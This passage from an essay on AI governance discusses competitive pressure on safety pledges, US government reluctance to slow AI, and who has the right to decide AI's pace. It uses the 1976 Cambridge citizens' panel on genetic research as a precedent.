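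Competition had already weakened an earlier promise in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is the pressure that Fisher and Severini describe, and it affected a company that had been unusually willing to slow down. Outside evaluators could help if each company is willing to go slowly as long as its rivals do. If each company gains by racing whatever the others do, evaluators can reveal that one has broken an agreement, but someone else has to enforce it.

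The American government was unwilling to do that. President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On the same day, he and six technology companies signed a legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. A forecaster could reasonably predict that the United States will probably not slow AI down soon. But that prediction would depend on a president's policy, and a president can change a policy or lose office.

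The critics of inevitability therefore want to know who decides how fast AI develops and what it is for, and by what right. A company has a legal right to train a model on its own computers, but it is much less clear that this entitles it to set the pace for people who would bear the risks and have no say in the company. An elected president has a better claim to decide for Americans, but not for anyone else. Fisher and Severini add that politicians have relied too heavily on technical experts, since much of the disagreement is about history and philosophy. They would bring in philosophers and political theorists, who have useful knowledge but no more right to decide than engineers.

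Ordinary citizens have settled a question like this before. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT that combined genes from different organisms. It appointed a panel of residents, most of them without scientific training. The panel spent months questioning scientists on both sides, then recommended letting the research go ahead with additional safeguards, and the council agreed. Cambridge later became one of the world's leading centres of biotechnology. The council could decide the matter because the laboratories, and most of the people who feared an accident, were in the same city. An AI model trained in one country can affect people everywhere, and no council represents all of them.
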